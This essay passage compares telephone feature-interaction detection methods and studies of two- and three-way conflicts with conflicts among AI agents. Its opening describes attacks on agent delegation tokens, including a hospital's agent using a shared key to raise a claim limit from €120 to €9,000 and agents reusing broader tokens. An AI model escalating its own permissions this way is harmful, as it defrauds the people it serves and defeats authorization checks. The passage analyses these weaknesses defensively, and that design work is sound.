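Donno and colleagues tested a design that records the path without checking that permissions narrow. In their invented example, an insurance claim passed from a client to a patient's agent, then a hospital's agent, then an insurer's agent, along a route they all knew in advance. The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks. The remaining attack added permission to approve reimbursements to the permissions that the patient's agent had given the hospital's agent. The path check accepted it because the right participants still appeared in the right order. The test covered only that check, and an outsider without the secret key could not have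 used this attack to defeat the whole system.

A dishonest insider could alter the authorisation because the participants shared the one secret key that protected it. In a separate test, the hospital's agent used this key to raise the maximum claim from €120 to €9,000, and every check passed. In an earlier version of the delegation draft, *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), Asor notes that macaroons, an older type of token, have the same weakness because every service that can verify one also holds the key for making them.

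In a reply to Niyikiza's proposal, Neil (2026) pointed out that deriving a narrower token leaves the broader one valid, and asked what would stop an agent from sending the broader token back to an agent higher up the chain. Narrowing also does not protect a shared budget, since the agency's agent could give each of three brokers a token for the full $500. *Bounded Agents* addresses the budget problem by having the infrastructure track cumulative limits for the whole session.

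The agreement among these designs is less impressive than one would expect from their number. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the common advice (keep the chain, narrow it at each hop, tie it to a task and leave an audit trail) as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

An agent may be unable to apply a restriction even if it arrives intact. A company might limit hotel prices by employee grade, but the broker's agent doesn't know the employee's grade. *SARC* (2026) handles such cases by running the check at the last point in the chain where the necessary information is available. Here, the agency's agent would compare the price with the employee's limit before letting the broker's agent confirm the room.

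## How telephone engineers looked for conflicts, and what their methods require

Telephone engineers also had to work out where to run a check and what information it needed. Some of their methods check for conflicts at design time, before a set of features goes into service, and others do so at run time, during a call. Many compare two features at a time. The underlying ideas usually extend to three, but the work of applying them grows quickly.

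### The test for two features and for three

Calder and colleagues give the basic test in the notation of logic. Feature F1 has a property P1 that it should satisfy, such as "a caller who hides their number hears a refusal", and feature F2 has a property P2. The expression F1 ⊨ P1 means that F1 satisfies P1 when no other feature is present. Suppose that F1 ⊨ P1 and F2 ⊨ P2. The question is then whether

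F1 ⊕ F2 ⊨ P1 ∧ P2,

where ⊕ means running the features together and ∧ means "and". If the combination breaks either property, the features interact.

For three features, the tester checks whether F1 ⊕ F2 ⊕ F3 ⊨ P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3. The tester also needs the results for the three pairs, because a failure might come from two features that conflict even without the third. If every feature passes alone, there are four possible outcomes.

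| The three pairs | All three together | What the tester has found |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | Pass | No conflict, as far as these properties go |
| All pass | Fail | A three-way conflict |
| At least one fails | Fail | A conflict between two features, and perhaps another that needs all three |
| At least one fails | Pass | A conflict between two features that the third one hides |

In the earlier example of call screening, area number calling and an authorisation check, the property to check for each feature is that its database look-up succeeds. If the exchange allows only two look-ups per call, every pair of features passes the check, but the three together fail it.

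### What engineers write down

Calder and colleagues sort the formal design-time methods into three families. In one, engineers write down only the features' properties, and a program looks for contradictions between them. The engineers don't have to describe how a feature works inside, so a contradiction applies however the features are built.

Another family of methods uses only descriptions of behaviour. Engineers describe each feature as a set of states with steps between them, and a program runs the descriptions together and searches for general signs of trouble, such as a deadlock, in which every part waits for another, or a point where two different steps are possible and no rule determines which to take. Calder and colleagues suggest that this approach may be better at finding unpredicted conflicts, since nobody has to say what the features are for. If the model included all three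 office agents that each reserve a file and wait for another, the program would find their deadlock. The overspent event budget would still be missed, because all three purchases go through without any agent getting stuck.

The remaining family uses both kinds of description. A program searches the combined behaviour for a sequence of steps that breaks a property. This would catch the overspend if somebody had written down that total spending must stay within $200.

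### Looking for contradictions

In *Feature Specification and Automated Conflict Detection*, Felty and Namjoshi compare properties written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, one property of call forwarding is that whenever a call arrives while the subscriber is busy, it eventually goes to the other number, unless the caller hangs up first.

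When checking two features for conflict, Felty and Namjoshi consider only sequences of events in which both features come into play repeatedly and no caller hangs up before the features have finished. Without these restrictions, the check would find very few conflicts, because two features that deal with incoming calls both satisfy their properties if nobody ever calls. The sequences must also obey axioms about the telephone system, for example that a caller can't hear a busy tone while the exchange is forwarding the same call. Two features conflict if they can come into play together, but every such sequence breaks at least one of their properties.

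The conflicts a tool finds depend on its axioms. Suppose a subscriber has call forwarding on busy and anonymous call rejection, which plays a refusal to callers who hide their numbers. If an anonymous caller rings while the line is busy, one feature should forward the call and the other should refuse it. Felty and Namjoshi's tool at first found no conflict, because no axiom prevented the exchange from doing both with the same call. It found the conflict once they added such an axiom.

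A check that finds no conflict therefore doesn't rule one out. An axiom may be missing, or the model may have too few telephones for the conflict to occur. Any conflict the check does find is real for the properties and axioms as written, although a person may then decide that a property was too strict.

Felty and Namjoshi tested ten features in pairs, using about 50 axioms, and found conflicts in 27 of the 45 pairs. Their tool compared one property from each feature at a time, so it would miss a conflict that needs two properties from the same feature, as in the earlier case of the customer's agent with two delivery rules.

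They left tests of more than two features for future work, but their results show where such tests could start. Ten features form 120 groups of three. If a pair in a group already conflicts, engineers can't tell from a failure of all three together whether there is also a conflict that needs all three, so results are easiest to interpret for groups whose pairs all pass. Only ten groups meet that condition, and nine of them include distinctive ringing, a feature that conflicted with nothing. Testing only those ten would not be enough, because the other 110 may also contain conflicts that need all three features, and engineers may not notice them until they have resolved the conflicts between pairs.

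### Searching every state

Calder and Miller (2006), in *Feature interaction detection by pairwise analysis of LTL properties*, check behaviour against properties. LTL is linear temporal logic, the kind that Felty and Namjoshi use. Their technique is model checking, in which a program examines the states that a system can reach. In outline, it works like this:

1. An engineer describes the basic call service and the features in Promela, a language for modelling processes that run side by side and exchange messages.
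2. The engineer writes the properties that each feature should satisfy.
3. The engineer chooses how many telephones to include and which of them have which features.
4. A model checker called SPIN tests whether a property holds when only its own feature is present.
5. The engineer adds the other feature and repeats the test. If the property held before and now fails, the two features interact.

The number of states soon becomes a problem. If one telephone can be in 20 states, four telephones can be in up to 160,000 combinations of states, and five in up to 3.2 million. The number of cases grows too, because a feature can belong to any telephone and refer to any other.

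Calder and Miller reduce the work partly through symmetry. Suppose there are four identical telephones, one rule that blocks calls from one telephone to another, and one rule that forwards calls from one telephone to another. Each rule can be placed in 12 ways, which gives 144 arrangements. Many differ only in the names of the telephones, so checking seven distinct arrangements gives the answer for all 144. One of the seven is the familiar case in which Alice blocks calls to Carol and Bob forwards his calls to Carol. Calder and Miller also use bisimulation, a proof that two models match step for step, so that results for one apply to the other.

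Symmetry helps less with three features. Adding another rule of the same kind raises the number of arrangements to 1,728, of which 74 are distinct. That is more than ten times as many cases as for two rules, and each model has an extra feature.

Pairwise model checking does not test any group of three features, or any property that nobody wrote down. In their review, Calder and colleagues also warn that the results concern a model, and are useful only if engineers can relate them back to the real system.

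Checking a few telephones can sometimes cover a much larger network. No program can decide for every system whether a property holds regardless of the number of components, but Miller and Calder, in *A generic approach for the automatic verification of featured, parameterised systems*, solve the problem for certain features. They model the telephones under test in full and replace all the others with a single component that can reproduce any of their externally visible behaviour. If the property holds with this component in place, it holds for any number of telephones. Calder and Miller, in *Generalising Feature Interactions in Email*, obtain similar results for email systems with any number of users.

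The other telephones may also have features, but only "safe" ones. An engineer can tell whether a feature is safe by looking at the form of its rules. Nearly all the features that Miller and Calder classify are safe, because only one party manages each feature, whether the subscriber, the person at the other end or a third party. The exception is return when free, which sometimes acts because the subscriber has it and sometimes because the other person does.

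This guarantees that two features that pass a pairwise check will still pass in a larger group, but only if three conditions hold. The property being checked must concern only the telephones under test, the features on those telephones must not involve any other telephones, and any extra features must be on other telephones. If Alice adds a third feature to her own line, the engineer needs a new check.

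### Choosing what to test

| Number of features | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66 | 220 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

These counts don't include testing each feature against a second copy of itself, which would add 12 or 100 tests and could reveal forwarding loops.

Information about pairs of services grows quadratically with the number of services, not "exponentially" as Calder and colleagues write. Doubling the number of features from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900. The number of possible *sets* of features does grow exponentially. With enough effort, a company with 100 features could fill in a table of every pair, but nobody could test all of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ sets.

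#### Filtering

Engineers often use a quick filter to discard unlikely combinations before detailed analysis. In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*, Reiff-Marganiec (2002) cites work by Nakamura and colleagues, whose filter removed about half of the possible scenarios. Detailed analysis then found interactions in about 42% of the rest, or roughly a fifth of all the possible scenarios.

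A sensible filter for three-way conflicts selects features that draw on the same limited resource or appear in the same rule. If only eight of 100 features use database look-ups, a tester worried about the look-up limit has 56 groups of three to examine instead of 161,700. Keeping only the groups that contain a suspicious pair would discard those in which every pair is harmless, which are the groups the filter is meant to find.

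#### Covering every pair in larger tests

In the pairwise checks discussed so far, two features run with every other feature absent. Software testers also use "pairwise testing" to mean something else. They switch on many features in each test and arrange the tests so that every two features appear at least once in each combination of on and off. A set of tests like this is a covering array. Four tests are enough for the three features that use look-ups:

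| Test | Call screening | Area number calling | Authorisation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | off |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | off | on | on |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off, so the tests cover every pair. But no test has all three features on, so the tester misses the three-way conflict. If the tester swaps every "on" and "off" in the table, the four new tests also cover every pair, but one of them has all three features on and fails. Tests that cover every pair may therefore catch or miss a conflict among three features.

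Covering arrays need few tests; seven are enough for 12 features. The tester runs one test with every feature off, then six tests in which each feature is on four times, with no two features on in the same four tests. There are 15 ways to choose four tests from six, which is enough for 12 features. Any two features are on together at least once, because four and four add up to more than six, and each is on at least once without the other, because their sets of four tests differ. By the same method, ten tests are enough for 100 features.

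These seven tests also happen to include most groups of three. Six to eight of the 220 groups are never on together, depending on which 12 of the 15 choices the tester uses. A tester can build a larger array that includes them all.

The array takes seven tests instead of 66, and it is better for finding out whether larger combinations of features work at all. Testing two features in isolation is better for finding the cause of a conflict, because the tester knows which features to investigate when a test fails. In the array, about eight features are on in each of the six later tests, so a failure has many possible causes. One of the extra features may also hide a conflict between two others, as voice mail hid the clash between call waiting and call forwarding.

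### Deciding during the call

Competing suppliers seldom share the details that design-time methods need, and new services may run together for the first time on a live network. In such cases, the system may have to detect conflicts at run time, when it must also resolve them.

#### Feature managers with tables of pairs

A feature manager is a program that monitors calls and controls which features may act. In Homayoon and Singh's version, which Calder and colleagues describe, tables record the relationships between pairs of features. The manager checks the status of one feature and then allows or blocks the other. Cain's patent *Apparatus for handling features in a telephone network* (1995) describes a manager that passes each call event to some of the features, which then prepare their responses. In a related design by Cain, the manager uses tables to pick features known not to interact.

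A table of pairs can't stop a three-way conflict. On the exchange with two look-ups, the table would list all three pairs as compatible, and the manager would let all three features act. Adding entries for groups of three would solve this problem, but a full table for 100 features would need 161,700 such entries.

Some managers use information about single features instead. Tsang and Magill run each feature alone in an isolated network and record its behaviour, and the manager uses these records during live calls. The number of records grows only in proportion to the number of features. Whether such a manager can find a three-way conflict depends on how it combines the records. For example, adding up the look-ups of all active features would reveal the problem, but comparing the records two at a time would not.

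#### Trying responses and undoing them

Marples and Magill's manager needs no prior information about the features. When more than one feature tries to handle the same event, the manager treats this as an interaction. It then tries possible responses, undoes them (a "rollback"), and uses a simple order of precedence to choose which one to make final (a "commit").

The manager is triggered when more than one feature handles the same event, so it can react to three features as well as to two. It would detect three delivery agents answering the same request for a slot. However, it would miss the overspent budget, because each agent places its own order and no two agents handle the same event. It can also raise false alarms, since several features may handle an event without conflicting.

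According to Reiff-Marganiec, the method works only where a single point controls the call, as in an office exchange, and it chooses a response crudely. His extension handles several points of control and makes the choice automatically. It builds the possible combined responses, removes duplicates, prefers those that satisfy the most features, and uses priorities to choose among the rest. In the delivery example, every slot satisfies two of the three agents, so priorities would only decide which agent is left unsatisfied.

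Trying every combined response also takes time. If each feature replies with two messages, there are six possible orders for the four messages from two features, and 90 for the six messages from three.

#### Fixed precedence orders

A simpler approach is to have features act one after another, in an order that engineers choose in advance. *Ordering Features by Category* (Zimmer and Atlee, 2012) gives the example of a subscriber with do-not-disturb voice mail and a return-call feature that records the numbers of incoming calls. If voice mail acts first, it takes the call and the return-call feature never records the number. Engineers can avoid this by putting the return-call feature first, since it records the number and then lets voice mail take the call.

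A single ordering of features can cover any number of them, so it can handle a conflict among three even if nobody knew about it. On the exchange with two look-ups, the last feature in the order would not get one. Choosing the order is hard because 12 features have 479,001,600 possible orders. Zimmer and Atlee simplify the choice by sorting 352 features into 14 categories, such as blocking, billing and redirecting calls. A program ranks the possible orders of the categories against general principles, and a human expert decides the order within each category.

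*Categorizing and Prioritizing Telephony Features* (Zimmer and Atlee, 2005), an earlier study of 35 features, illustrates the principles. One principle is that features should use real telephone numbers when deciding how to handle a call. A feature that turns a nickname into a number must therefore act on an outgoing call before a feature that blocks certain numbers.

Other researchers derive orders from tests of pairs. In a method by Elfe and colleagues, a program tests two features in one order, tries the reverse if the result breaks a constraint, and consults the user if both orders fail. A three-way conflict can appear when engineers put the results for several pairs together. Suppose three AI agents prepare a document:

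- The redactor must act before the fact-checker, because the fact-checker sends the text to an outside service.
- The fact-checker must act before the translator, because it has to check the author's own wording.
- The translator must act before the redactor, because it sometimes adds names that the original leaves out.

Each pair has a workable order, but no order works for all three. Running the redactor twice would solve the problem. Zimmer and Atlee similarly split a category of features into smaller categories when it doesn't fit anywhere in their sequence.

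#### Negotiation

Griffeth and Velthuijsen use programs called negotiating agents, which exchange proposals and counterproposals until they find a goal that all of them accept. The agents can negotiate directly, use a negotiator that suggests solutions from past experience, or leave the decision to an arbitrator. Griffeth and Velthuijsen focus on using a negotiator.

This method can detect a conflict among three agents if all three take part in the same negotiation. For the delivery slots, a negotiator that proposed each slot in turn would receive one refusal every time and could conclude that no agreement exists. Three separate negotiations between pairs would miss the conflict because each would succeed.

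Negotiation also depends on knowing beforehand which goals interfere with each other. Griffeth and Velthuijsen's method ran on an experimental platform, but Calder and colleagues found no conclusive report of its success. Another version, by Buhr and colleagues, became part of a commercial product. Its agents write their intentions on a "blackboard", a shared data space that other agents can read and change. This suits groups of three or more because each agent can see everyone's intentions at once.

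Many run-time methods favour one feature over the others. In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023) contrast such "winner-takes-all" methods with their own, which loosens the requirements while the system runs. In the office example, this could mean cutting each of the three $90 purchases to $66 instead of cancelling one. That would work for flowers, but not for a delivery slot that an agent can only accept or refuse.

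When no acceptable resolution is available, many systems end the call. Calder and colleagues point out that this may be reasonable, because a single call is cheap and a more complicated resolution might confuse the users. Stopping a half-finished order between three companies could be much more expensive.

### What a language-model agent can supply

All the methods in the table below predate AI agents based on language models. The right-hand column is therefore inferred from how such agents work and has not been tested.

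| Method | Information or ability it needs | Can a language-model agent supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing properties | Exact statements of what each agent must do, and axioms about the system they share | Partly. A model can draft the statements, but a person must check them, and the agent may not follow them |
| Model checking | A complete description of each agent's behaviour | No for the language model itself, but yes for the fixed software around it |
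| Filtering | A list of the resources and actions that each agent uses | Mostly, from its permissions and the logs of its tools |
| Covering arrays | Agents that a tester can switch on and off and run together | Yes within one company, but each combination needs many runs |
| Manager with a table of pairs | A verdict on every pair | Yes, from comparisons of alignment cards, but errors in the cards carry over |
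| Rollback manager | Messages in a known format, and actions that it can undo | Partly. It can supply the messages, but it can't take back a payment or an email |
| Precedence order | Each agent's purpose, and a ranking that everyone accepts | It can state its purpose, but the owners must agree on the ranking |
| Negotiation | Goals, and the outcomes that each agent would accept | Yes, more easily than a telephone feature could, but its statements may be false or change |

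Comparing properties requires exact statements, which alignment cards don't provide because their value labels have no definitions. Calder and colleagues warned in 2002 that a standard format for exchanging information does not prevent feature interactions, because engineers also need to specify what the information means. Felty and Namjoshi had to translate English standards into logic by hand, and they note that this step can't be formalized. A language model could speed up the translation, but it could also leave out an important exception.

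Testing is harder because a language model may respond differently to the same input. Suppose a conflict appears in 5% of runs, independently each time. A tester needs 59 runs of the right combination for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing 12 agents this way takes 3,894 runs for all the pairs and 12,980 for all the groups of three. The seven tests in the covering array would need 413 runs, although the extra agents in those tests may change how often the conflict appears.

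Rollback could work better than the table suggests if the system intervenes early enough. A manager could collect the steps that several agents propose, check them for conflicts, and only then allow any payments or messages. It should carry out the exact proposal it checked, because asking the model again might produce a different one. If the agents came from different companies, someone would have to run a manager that all of them trust.

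Engineers could also use model checking without trying to predict what the language model will do. Miller and Calder's stand-in for the other telephones can do anything that those telephones could do. Engineers could treat an AI agent the same way, as a component that may take any action its permissions allow, at any time. A property that holds under this assumption holds whatever the language model does, provided the surrounding software enforces the permissions. However, the method would produce false alarms about actions that the agent would never take.

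For the office with a $200 budget, this kind of check would reveal a weakness in the rule that each agent must ask before any purchase above $66. Each agent could buy two $60 items without asking, so the three agents could spend $360. A limit of $66 on each agent's *total* spending would pass the check, because the three agents together could spend no more than $198.

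## How often a conflict needs three features: the contests and later searches

Testing groups of three as well as pairs takes much more work, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often a conflict appears only when three features are combined. Telephone researchers held two public contests that might have produced an estimate, and software engineers have counted how many conditions must coincide for ordinary programs to fail.

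### A contest about pairs

Griffeth and three colleagues set the first contest for a 1998 workshop on feature interactions, and *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000) gives its timetable. Entrants received ten features on 15 February and had until 15 July to report the interactions among them. They then received two more features and had until 1 August to check these against each other and the original ten. Six teams entered, and judging took place in August and September. The organising committee had its own list of valid interactions, meaning those it believed the features contained.

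Contest entrants had to use automated tools and work from the features' requirements. According to *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000), their task was to find pairwise interactions. They had no reason to test three features together, so we can't infer from the contest whether three-way conflicts are rare.

The winning team used a testing program called Lutess. As du Bousquet (1999), in *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking*, explains, the team chose testing partly because model checking had often run out of time or memory in their earlier work. Their method had four steps:

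1. The team translated the official diagram of each feature into a small program for each person involved, such as the caller, the person called and the person who receives a forwarded call.
2. They combined these programs into a simulated network of four telephones, with at most two different features in use.
3. Lutess chose the users' actions at random, within physical limits. For example, nobody can hang up twice without lifting the receiver in between.
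4. Another program, the oracle, compared the network's responses with the properties that each feature should satisfy, and reported any violation.

The team tested 78 configurations, which matches the 66 possible pairs of different features plus each of the 12 features paired with a copy of itself. They ran each configuration through 10 to 20 random sequences of 1,000 to 10,000 steps.

### What the winning tool missed

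Lutess found 83 interactions. The committee's list did not include 14 of them, and Lutess missed 19 that were on the list. If the other 69 were all valid, the list had 88 entries and the winning tool found 78% of them. (du Bousquet also says that three-quarters of the 83 were valid, which would make it 77%.)

Most of the 14 invalid results came from how the team interpreted the requirements. One feature, Teen Line, blocks outgoing calls during homework hours unless the caller enters a code. The team inferred that the subscriber should not be charged for any calls during those hours unless someone entered the code. But if the subscriber also forwards incoming calls, each forwarded call adds a charge. Lutess reported this as a violation, although the committee had never required Teen Line to prevent charges.

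The team missed these interactions because it had not thought to write the properties that would have exposed them. Hanging up ends a call under most features, but under call waiting it can be one step in a call that continues. The requirements did not define the end of a call, so the oracle had no property to check.

The result also depended on how the simulation combined two active features. The team tried giving one feature priority, so that its messages replaced the other's, and tried letting both features' messages through, which exposed more interactions. For example, Alice's phone displays callers' numbers, and she forwards her calls to Bob. If both features' messages get through, her phone shows the caller's number even though the call rings at Bob's. If forwarding has priority, it blanks Alice's display and the fault doesn't appear in the test.

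du Bousquet then ran a model checker called Lesar on 12 of the pairs, where Lutess had found 12 interactions. Lesar found only six. The other six were in four pairs that were too large for it to analyse, and cutting the network from four users to three did not help. Where Lesar did finish, it could prove that a property always held, which random testing can't do. Even then, it once proved a property that was actually false, because the description of what users could do was too narrow.

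researchr's page for the journal *Computer Networks* lists three published entries besides the winner's, all using different methods. One used LOTOS, a language for describing communicating processes, another separated a feature's foreground behaviour from its background behaviour, and the third used a hybrid model. Because the tools describe features so differently, we should expect them to disagree even when each works as intended. The committee's list is not a complete reference either, since it records what the committee believed.

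Even the winning tool missed about a fifth of the interactions between two features. So when three features fail together after every pair has passed, the cause may still be a pair that the tool should have rejected. To rule this out, the tester would have to recheck the three pairs against the exact property that failed.

### The search for a "true" three-way interaction

For the next workshop's contest, the organisers did encourage entrants, on the website FIW'00, to consider interactions between three features as well as the usual two. They wanted to compare automated tools and hoped to produce a catalogue of interactions. In the last phase, which closed in February 2000, they added two features that FIW'00 describes in detail. Call transfer lets a subscriber connect two other people and leave the call, and group ringing makes three phones ring until somebody answers one. Both features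 involve at least three phones, but their conflicts don't necessarily involve three features.

Several teams entered. The detailed results went into a printed book, which FIW'00's *Proceedings* page offered to readers by e-mail, and the contest's web pages give no count of three-way interactions. The main finding is available second-hand from Fantechi and colleagues, who report that participants distinguished interactions that reduce to a clash between two features from "true" three-way interactions, which exist only when all three features are present. The contest produced no example of a true one, and its reports contain an unproven claim that none exist. Fantechi and colleagues don't say how many groups of three the entrants tested, which matters because finding none in ten groups would be much weaker evidence than finding none in 200.

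Some methods could not have found a true three-way interaction. Fantechi and colleagues describe a common approach in which an expert lists pairs of conflicting actions, such as opening and closing the same door, and a program looks for features that trigger both actions. The program can find a three-way interaction only if the expert lists three actions that conflict together although no two of them do, so it will miss these interactions if the expert considers only pairs.

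Fantechi and colleagues' proof that checking pairs is enough is stronger evidence, but it uses a broader pairwise test than the one used for agents here. Their test may start from any state in which both features can act, including states that neither feature would bring about. The insurer's three agents show the difference. The auditing agent can work unless decisions are fast *and* the records are gone. If the office is already working fast, deleting the records stops the auditing agent, so Fantechi and colleagues' test would find a conflict between that agent and the data-minimising agent. But if those two agents work alone in an office that starts slow, neither speeds it up, so the pairwise check used here passes. The conflict appears only when the speed agent joins.

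The theorem is therefore compatible with three-way conflicts as defined for agents. It also suggests a way to find some of them by testing only two agents at a time, starting each test from states that an absent agent might create. This would produce more false alarms. In an office with no speed agent, the test would still flag the auditing and minimal-data agents, even though they work well together there.

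Fantechi and colleagues accept that their result does not cover features that use up a shared resource, such as memory or computing time, so it also does not cover conflicts like the one over the office's event budget.

### Eighty-two interactions in twelve services

Twelve years after the first workshop, Kawauchi and Ohta (2004) published what was, to their knowledge, the first detection method designed for three features. In *An Algorithm for Detecting 3-Way Feature Interactions*, they studied examples of three-way interactions, identified a mechanism behind them and based a search procedure on it. They call the procedure heuristic. It generalises from examples, so it is not guaranteed to find interactions that arise in some other way.

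*Mechanism for 3-way Feature Interactions Occurrence* also discusses the need to decide which phones to give each service, because a test can miss an interaction if the services are on the wrong phones. For example, Alice's block on calls to Carol clashes with Bob's forwarding only if Bob forwards his calls to Carol.

Kawauchi and Ohta applied the procedure to 120 combinations drawn from 12 services and detected 82 three-way interactions. These occurred in 42 of the combinations (35%), because one combination can go wrong in several ways.

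That share may not hold for all 220 groups of three among the 12 services. If the 120 combinations were all different groups of three, 100 groups were not tested. The share for the full set would be 19% if none of those 100 had an interaction, and 65% if they all did. Ten services form exactly 120 groups of three, so Kawauchi and Ohta may have left two services out of this test, but that is a guess.

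It is harder to tell how many of the 82 are minimal three-way conflicts, in which three services together violate a requirement that each pair of them satisfies. Kawauchi and Ohta's abstracts describe neither the mechanism nor such a condition, and participants in the 2000 contest had also used "three-way interaction" for cases that reduce to a pair. Some of the 82 might therefore not count under this stricter definition. Anyone with the original service descriptions could settle this by removing one service at a time and rechecking the requirement, which would take 246 tests.

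Even so, researchers who looked for three-way interactions reported 82 of them, which weakens the case for treating the 2000 contest as proof that three features add nothing new. The committee's list for the 1998 contest, which also covered 12 features, had roughly 88 interactions between pairs. The two sets of features and definitions may differ, so the numbers can't be compared directly, but 82 is far more than the handful one would expect if three-way interactions were very rare.

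### How many conditions it takes to make software fail

Engineers outside telephony have asked a similar question about software faults. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, count the conditions needed to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

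They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system that collects and stores scientific data, and compared the results with those of earlier studies. The table shows the share of errors that tests of one or two conditions could catch. The web server row uses the more detailed percentages in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*.

| Software | Caught by testing all pairs of conditions | Left over |
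|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (109 recalls) | 97% | 3% |
| NASA data system (329 reports) | 93% | 7% |
| Web server | About 70% | About 30% |
| Spacecraft planner: correctness and convergence faults | Over 80% | Under 20% |
| Spacecraft planner: engine and interface faults | About half | About half |

For the medical devices, the remaining 3% is three recalls, and the most complicated needed four conditions. These figures come from the 109 of 342 recalls that had enough detail to count conditions. The web server results are less reassuring, since about 20% of failures needed exactly three conditions and about 10% needed more. No failure in the server or a web browser needed more than six. Some bug reports for these two programs were unclear about which conditions mattered, and the researchers counted the doubtful conditions, so the true numbers may be lower.

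Kuhn and colleagues found no clear sign that faults become harder to trigger once a product is in use. Failures in the products already in use took fewer conditions to trigger than those in the development projects. They had expected the opposite, because the easy faults would already be gone by the time a product was in use.

*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, where Kuhn worked, says that testing all pairs is not enough and recommends covering every combination of four to six conditions. An earlier NIST summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence from six studies "certainly not conclusive". One of those studies used errors that researchers had planted.

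Counting conditions is also different from counting features. Three conditions can all be settings of one feature, and a failure that needs two features may need five conditions. Kuhn and colleagues add that their approach may work less well for software whose faults depend on the order of events. Telephone features depend heavily on order, as in the example of the caller who rang 911 before calling her friend.

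### Counting features in configurable software

Programs that users can assemble from optional features allow a closer comparison. Apel and colleagues examined four: the Linux operating-system kernel, the BusyBox set of Unix tools, the GCC compiler and the Apache web server. All four had interactions among three or more features. Many of these interactions involved three to 11 features, and one in Linux involved 34.

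The interactions in Linux were sections of code that the compiler includes only when a particular set of features is on, and those in BusyBox were paths through the program that exist only with certain features. Neither kind of interaction is a failure. The counts for GCC and Apache cover faults and changes in speed, which are closer to what a user would notice. Interactions among three or more features were rare in those counts. Apel and colleagues nonetheless suggest that their results cast doubt on the common practice of testing only pairs. The Linux and BusyBox figures support that doubt only if code that needs many features is also likely to fail.

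Testing features only in pairs can miss a mistake. Fantechi and colleagues discuss a textbook program with optional features for undoing a change, locking data and keeping a log. One line writes a log entry when an undo fails because the data is locked. The compiler includes that line only if all three features are on, so a tester who tried only two at a time would never run it, and a mistake in it would affect only customers who have all three. Fantechi and colleagues do not count such a mistake as a feature interaction, because it is in the code from the start and a tool that reads the whole program could find it.

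Counts of interactions in mature programs may also be too low. Apel and colleagues point out that developers may already have fixed many of them, and recommend studying earlier versions too. Testing every combination is feasible for Apache, whose nine features allow only 512, but not for Linux, which has 9,102 features.

### Rare in each group, common in total

These results have two possible explanations. Conflicts that need three features may be uncommon, in which case checking pairs is a good first filter. The medical and NASA figures support this, as does the rarity of larger interactions in GCC and Apache. Or researchers may have found few such conflicts because few researchers looked for them. The 1998 contest covered only pairs, the winning team's simulation could hold only two features, and Kawauchi and Ohta found many three-feature conflicts once they searched for them.

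The evidence justifies checking pairs first, but not stopping there. In most of the systems that Kuhn and colleagues reviewed, tests of pairs would have caught the great majority of the faults, and these tests take little effort to run. But once engineers have fixed everything that tests of pairs can reveal, every remaining conflict needs at least three conditions. In the NASA system, about 23 of the 329 reports (7%) would remain.

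The number of features also matters, because adding features increases the number of groups of three faster than the number of pairs. A set of *n* features has (*n* − 2)/3 times as many groups of three as pairs. If 20% of pairs conflict and only 1% of groups of three have a conflict that needs all three members, the three-way conflicts outnumber the pairwise ones once there are more than 62 features.

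| Features | Conflicts between two | Conflicts that need three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 13 | 2 |
| 100 | 990 | 1,617 |

With these invented rates, conflicts that need three features outnumber those between two once there are more than 62 features. Three-way conflicts can therefore be rare in each group of features but not in the catalogue as a whole. A telephone company selling 100 features would have to worry about them, while a customer who uses five would probably never encounter one.

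### Why the rates do not carry over to AI agents

Someone who wants to deploy five AI agents can't soundly apply these percentages to them. Kawauchi and Ohta's 35% is not a sound basis for expecting problems in about three or four of the ten groups of three, nor is the medical-device figure a sound basis for assuming there is little risk beyond pairs.

One problem is that the studies count the conditions that trigger a failure, which can differ from the number of agents needed to cause it. If a tester treats total spending as a single setting, the office's overspent budget is a failure with one condition, spending above $200, even though it takes three agents to spend that much. A table of failures by number of conditions would put this case among the easiest to find.

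The rates also depend on which features the researchers chose and what they required of them. Even with written specifications, the contest committee rejected the Teen Line result because it disagreed about a requirement. The undefined labels on alignment cards leave more room for disagreement, so two testers could get very different conflict rates from the same agents. The agents' work also affects the rates, because a team that shares a budget, a calendar and a set of files has more ways to produce a three-way conflict than a team whose members rarely use the same resources.

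The behaviour of language-model agents is also less stable. From a feature's official diagram, du Bousquet's team could build a simulation that responded the same way each time. A language-model agent may respond differently to the same input, and its supplier may replace the model between tests. A rate measured for one set of agents could therefore be out of date before anyone applied it to another.

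The owner of a large set of agents could instead estimate the rate of conflict in that set by picking groups of three at random from those whose pairs all pass, running each group on realistic tasks, and counting the groups that show a conflict. If 59 groups show none, the true rate is probably below 5%, provided the tests would reveal any conflict that exists. Among 12 agents whose pairs all pass, a rate of 5% would still mean 11 groups of three with a conflict that the pairwise checks missed.

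## What experiments with AI agents show

An owner who tests random groups of three agents will probably see some groups fail. Before counting a failure as a three-way conflict, the owner has to rule out simpler causes, such as two agents that clash only occasionally, or a task that gets harder when more agents share it. Few published experiments with AI agents were designed to rule out these causes.

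### What a fair test needs

A fair test of whether the insurer's auditing, speed and minimal-data agents have a three-way conflict could go like this:

1. Fix the agents, their instructions, the claims they handle and the requirement that defines a failure.
2. Run each pair on those claims many times, and continue only if all the pairs pass.
3. Run all three agents on the same claims, equally often.
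4. Run the group again with a slow agent in place of the fast one. If the failures stop, the combination of speed and missing notes caused them, and not merely the presence of a third agent.

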